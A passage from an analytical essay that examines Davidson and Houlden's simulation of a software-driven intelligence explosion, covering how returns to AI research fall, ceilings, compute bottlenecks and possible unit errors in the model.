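| 2.4 | *GATE*'s factor | 8.5 OOMs | 7x | 4 months |
| 2.4 | r constant until the last OOM | 10 OOMs | 56x | 3 months |
| 1.2 | r falls in equal steps | 1.8 OOMs | 1.12x | Decades |
| 1.2 | *GATE*'s factor | 2.3 OOMs | 1.03x | 16 months |
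| 1.2 | r constant until the last OOM | 10 OOMs | 3.2x | 7 months |

When r starts at 2.4, the form of the decline changes the peak speed tenfold but has little effect on the total time, because most of that time is spent on the early doublings, where the three forms give nearly the same results. When r starts at 1.2, the form greatly affects the total time. If r falls in equal steps, the first half of the distance takes about seven months, but the next 4.5 OOMs take decades, because r gets so low that each doubling takes several times as long as the one before.

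*GATE*'s factor starts to slow progress immediately, so an r above 1 isn't enough for progress to accelerate. With 11 OOMs of headroom and p at 0.3, r has to start above about 1.15. With 6 OOMs, it has to start above about 1.3, so a loop that started at 1.2 would slow down from the start.

The third form behaves in almost the same way as logistic growth, a common textbook curve that looks exponential at first and then levels off. Toby Ord (2026) gives logistic growth as an example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Its slowing factor depends on the ratio of the current level to the limit, not on the number of OOMs left, so one OOM below the limit it has reduced the growth rate by only 10%. Applying a factor of this kind to the loop with r at 2.4 gives a peak of 51x after 10.2 OOMs.

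Ord argues that a model of explosive growth can be useful even though it must eventually fail. If the ceiling is many OOMs away, the model may fit for only a short time but over a very large range of capability. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for the power of efficiency in the growth equation. With p at 0.3, a value of 1.2 in Davidson and Houlden's sense is 1.05 in his.)

### How constant r could stay

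Some forecasts describe what would happen if r didn't fall. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing at ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

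That would use up a lot of headroom. Under Davidson and Houlden's rule, with r constant, the pace rises tenfold after 1/(p(1 − 1/r)) OOMs:

| r | OOMs needed if p is 0.3 | OOMs needed if p is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 20 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 3 |
| 1.9 | 7 | 2.1 |

If doubling the workforce doubled the pace, a tenfold acceleration could happen well within most estimates of the headroom. If p is 0.3, software would have to improve by at least 7 OOMs first, and r would probably have fallen a lot by then. So an estimate of r from past data can't support a forecast of tenfold acceleration without an estimate of p and some reason to think the ceiling is far away.

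Physical delays could also end the acceleration before falling returns do. If the first doubling takes 11 days, then at 56 times that speed software doubles about every five hours. Ord defines the generation time as the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, and shows that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. He expects faster-than-exponential progress to end when developers can no longer shorten it. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more. Developers could avoid some of that delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, but nobody knows how far this would work.

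### The simulation

Davidson and Houlden ran their model many times, drawing each input at random from a range:

| Input | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress from full automation | 2x | 8x | 32x |
| Starting r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Each of the first three inputs has its probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a speed-up between 2x and 4x is as likely as one between 16x and 32x. On these assumptions, r starts above 1 in 58% of runs. The distance to the ceiling has its probability spread evenly on an ordinary scale.

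The initial speed-up depends on how capable the first fully automated system is. Davidson and Houlden define this system as one that replaces every human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Five AI researchers surveyed about such a system gave answers that imply software progress would be about 10 times as fast. Their estimates for separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, came to 28x in total. The growth equation gives 15x (30^0.3 for the extra copies times 30^0.5 for the faster thinking). Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8x, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easy improvements.

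They measure the results in years of AI progress at the recent rate. They attribute half of that progress to software, so one year of AI progress from software alone requires two years' worth of software progress. For scale, the step from GPT-2 to ChatGPT took three years.

The first three rows below are their results. The last row is a comparison with no feedback, in which software progress stays at its initial speed and never meets a ceiling.

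| Case | At least 3 years of progress in 1 year | At least 3 years in 4 months | At least 10 years in 1 year | At least 10 years in 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main simulation | 57% | 41% | 18% | 12% |
| Allowing for the time to retrain models | 57% | 41% | 19% | 14% |
| Automation arrives gradually | 59% | 48% | 32% | 24% |
| Constant speed, no ceiling | 60% | 21% | 17% | 0% |

Davidson and Houlden summarise the one-year results as roughly 60% and 20%, almost the same as the results at constant speed. Three years of AI progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as it has recently, and the initial speed-up alone is at least that large in 60% of draws. Some simulation runs accelerate and others slow down, but these differences roughly cancel over a full year.

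The 60% figure therefore depends mostly on the estimated initial speed-up, and much of that estimate comes from asking a handful of people. The figure contains very little information about the ceiling. This is also why it hardly changed when Davidson tested a higher ceiling.

The four-month results do depend on feedback. Compressing three years of progress into four months takes an average speed-up of 18x. The initial speed-up alone is enough in only 21% of draws, about half the simulated figure. Ten years in four months takes 60x, which no run could reach without accelerating. These extreme outcomes require a distant ceiling and an r that stays high for most of the way there. Davidson reports in the comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that the higher ceiling raised the chance of more than 15 years of progress in four months from about zero to about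 10%.

The median run is much less dramatic. It starts with r at 1.2, a speed-up of 8x and a ceiling 11 years away. Software progress speeds up slightly, returns to its initial speed after several months and then slows. The first year brings a little over four years of AI progress, compared with exactly four at constant speed.

#### Retraining and gradual automation

The retraining variant addresses part of Ord's objection about delays. If software progress becomes twice as fast, training runs must also become twice as fast, and developers can achieve this by using one doubling of efficiency to shorten runs instead of improving models. Davidson and Houlden estimate that when r is 2.5, the pace of software progress doubles after about five doublings of software without retraining and six with it.

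That makes acceleration slower, yet the chance of ten years of progress in one year didn't fall. One reason is that when progress slows, developers can let training runs get longer and put more of each efficiency gain into capability. The differences of one or two percentage points are also small enough to be noise, since a rerun of the main simulation gave 17% where the first had given 18%. But the variant assumes that developers can keep shortening training runs indefinitely. A minimum length would limit the fastest scenarios, where the ceiling matters most.

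In the other variant, the boost from AI starts at 10% and grows over five years as computation grows, until it reaches the full initial speed-up. The simulation starts further from the ceiling, with 9 to 19 years of progress remaining, and uses a median r of 1.7. The chance of ten years of progress in one year nearly doubles, from 17% to 32%. Davidson and Houlden attribute this increase to the more aggressive inputs, not to the gradual start.

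### Converting years of progress into doublings

The model uses doublings, so Davidson and Houlden convert the distance to the ceiling from orders of magnitude (OOMs). They count each OOM as one year of AI progress and say they convert each year into four doublings. One OOM is only 3.3 doublings, so their method turns 11 OOMs into 44 doublings instead of 37.

A bigger problem is that four doublings a year can't produce the published results. At that rate, the highest ceiling, 16 years, would be 64 doublings away. The paper assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, so 64 doublings equal 16 years of software progress, or 8 years of AI progress. No run could then reach ten years of AI progress, but the paper reports that 18% of runs did so within a single year.

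The simulation probably uses eight software doublings for each year of AI progress. Software doubles four times a year and accounts for half of progress, so eight makes the units consistent. A rough recalculation with eight doublings, holding p at 0.3, gives about 55% for three years of progress in one year and 16% for ten, close to the published figures.

Eight also roughly fits the paper's ratio of two doublings of software for each doubling of training efficiency. At that ratio, 11 OOMs of training efficiency equal 73 doublings of software. The rest of the difference comes from rounding 3.3 doublings a year up to four.

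With r falling in equal steps and p at 0.3, the choice of unit has a large effect on the peak speed:

| Doublings to the ceiling | How one gets there | Peak speed if r starts at 1.2 | Peak speed if r starts at 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 11 OOMs | 1.12x | 5.3x |
| 44 | 11 years at four doublings a year | 1.14x | 7.4x |
| 73 | 11 OOMs, each worth two OOMs of software | 1.25x | 28x |
| 88 | 11 years at eight doublings a year | 1.31x | 55x |

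For a loop that starts at r = 2.4, changing the unit can raise the peak about as much as keeping r constant until the last order of magnitude, though acceleration still ends 58% of the way to the ceiling in every row. Combining a ceiling from one paper with a growth rule from another therefore requires checking that both count the same kind of doubling.

### The starting value of r

Davidson and Houlden reach their median r of 1.2 by adjusting Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for training efficiency in computer vision in several steps. They double it to 2.8 because a gain in training efficiency also gives developers access to smarter models, then raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the initial training. They cut it to 3 because the computing power for experiments stops growing, and then to 1.7 with the correction for fixed hardware scale described earlier.

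The last step lowers r from 1.7 to 1.2 to account for the progress that people and weaker AI systems will make before full automation. Software will be closer to the ceiling by then, so r should be lower. Davidson and Houlden put the ceiling about 10 OOMs away, which means r falls by 0.17 per OOM. They allow for 3 OOMs of progress by 2030 and so subtract 0.51.

The multiplication is correct, but two of the inputs don't fit the rest of the paper. At the rate cited in the paper, one order of magnitude (OOM) every two years, 3 OOMs take six years. The paper came out in August 2025, which leaves about 4.4 years until 2030, enough for 2.2 OOMs at that rate. At the 0.4 OOMs a year that Cunningham and colleagues found for matching GPT-2, the same period gives 1.8 OOMs.

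The other input is the distance to the ceiling. The paper's estimate of roughly 10 OOMs counts from full automation, but r starts to decline today. If software gains 3 OOMs before full automation and 11 remain after it, the total is 14. Then r falls from 1.7 by 0.12 per OOM and reaches 1.7 × 11/14, or 1.34, at full automation. The variant with gradual automation calculates r this way, so the two versions of the model give different values of r at the same point.

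Correcting both inputs gives a starting r of about 1.4. Acceleration then lasts for 30% of the distance instead of 17%, or 3.2 OOMs instead of 1.8. But faster progress before automation would cancel the correction. At Epoch AI's overall guess of tenfold a year, software gains 4.4 OOMs by 2030, and r is 1.7 × 11/15.4, which is 1.2 again. These differences are all small compared with the simulation's range of 0.4 to 3.6. The earlier adjustments, such as the doubling for smarter models, are larger and harder to check.

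### Whether r falls in a straight line

There is no data on which form the decline takes. Davidson and Houlden chose equal steps for simplicity, and they say this assumption could easily be very wrong in either direction. They argue for some kind of decline because returns diminish more steeply in most fields than they have in software, so software may come to resemble the others. On older problems, improvement in single algorithms often stopped abruptly, while improvement in programs that combined many techniques slowed more gradually.

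Even careful measurement during the loop might not show how r is changing in time. In the example with 11 OOMs and a starting r of 2.4, after the first 2 OOMs (a hundredfold gain in efficiency), progress is 2.1 times as fast as at the start if r falls in equal steps, 1.8 times with *GATE*'s factor and 2.2 times if r is constant. Measurements of AI progress are far too noisy to distinguish these speeds, but the three paths lead to peaks of 5x, 7x and 56x respectively.

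Returns could also fall without ever reaching 1, if the ceiling is far enough away to ignore. In one of Ord's examples, the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of capability, so each OOM of capability adds the same amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. In Davidson and Houlden's terms, r falls towards 1 but stays above it, and progress accelerates as long as the equation holds. Economists usually model the loop with a fixed power of capability, which is convenient but leaves out curves like this one.

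#### A shortage of computation for experiments

In the growth equation, AI labour can substitute for experiments without limit. After 5 OOMs of software progress, there is 100,000 times as much AI labour for the same experimental hardware. With p at 0.3, the extra labour makes research about 32 times as fast. But if each improvement requires a certain number of large experiments, most of that labour is useless, and r falls long before software reaches the ceiling.

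Chan and colleagues report that the limited data available rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments need proportionally more computation as the largest training runs grow. It is unclear whether they do. Some ideas fail only at large scale, but researchers can already extrapolate from some very small experiments, and further research could improve these extrapolations. In the comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson also gives this kind of compute bottleneck as a reason r could well drop below 1 within 10 orders of magnitude, even if it starts above 1.

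In the model, an early shortage of chips has the same effect as a lower ceiling. Suppose the true ceiling is 11 OOMs away, but the developer's chips can't support the experiments needed to get past 4 OOMs. If r starts at 2.4 and falls to zero at 4 OOMs, acceleration ends after 2.3 OOMs and the speed peaks at 1.8 times its initial level. More chips would then restart progress, which wouldn't happen at the true ceiling.

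#### Two kinds of returns

With a single r, low returns in one part of the loop may also go unnoticed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses separate returns for making AI cheaper to run and for making it more capable. It finds that an explosion needs both to be above 1, so the lower of the two determines whether progress accelerates.

Returns to efficiency and returns to capability could fall at different rates. If efficiency had only 3 OOMs left and its returns fell by an equal amount with each OOM, from 2.4 to 0 at the limit, they would reach 1 after 1.75 OOMs. Acceleration would end there, even if capability still had 10 OOMs left and its returns were high. Averaging the two returns would give a value above 1 and wrongly forecast continued acceleration.

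#### A new paradigm

All three curves assume a fixed ceiling, but automated researchers might invent a kind of AI with a higher one. With 11 OOMs of headroom and a starting r of 2.4, r reaches 1 when 4.6 OOMs remain. If a new paradigm then added 5 OOMs of headroom, and r still depended on the remaining distance in the same way, r would jump back to about 2.1 and acceleration would continue for another 5 OOMs. But r might not follow the same line under the new paradigm, whose first versions could be worse than mature software of the old kind, as new technologies often are. Finding the new paradigm could also take a long time when r is low.

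Davidson and Houlden's simulation leaves out paradigm shifts and the opposite case, in which the current paradigm stops yielding improvements soon after full automation, so they say the model understates both extremes. They think progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as in recent years and might be more than 10 times as fast. They believe progress 30 times as fast would require either 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains after full automation or a major paradigm shift, and they consider the shift more likely.

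The shape of the curve matters little for less extreme forecasts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a software loop could increase effective training compute a millionfold (6 OOMs) within a decade. With 11 OOMs of headroom, this takes about nine months even in the slowest case in the comparison of the three forms, where r falls in equal steps from 1.2. If each OOM of training efficiency counts as two OOMs of software, it takes nearly two years. The forecast could still fail if the ceiling is less than 6 OOMs away, if r starts well below 1, or if the initial speed-up is much smaller than 8x.
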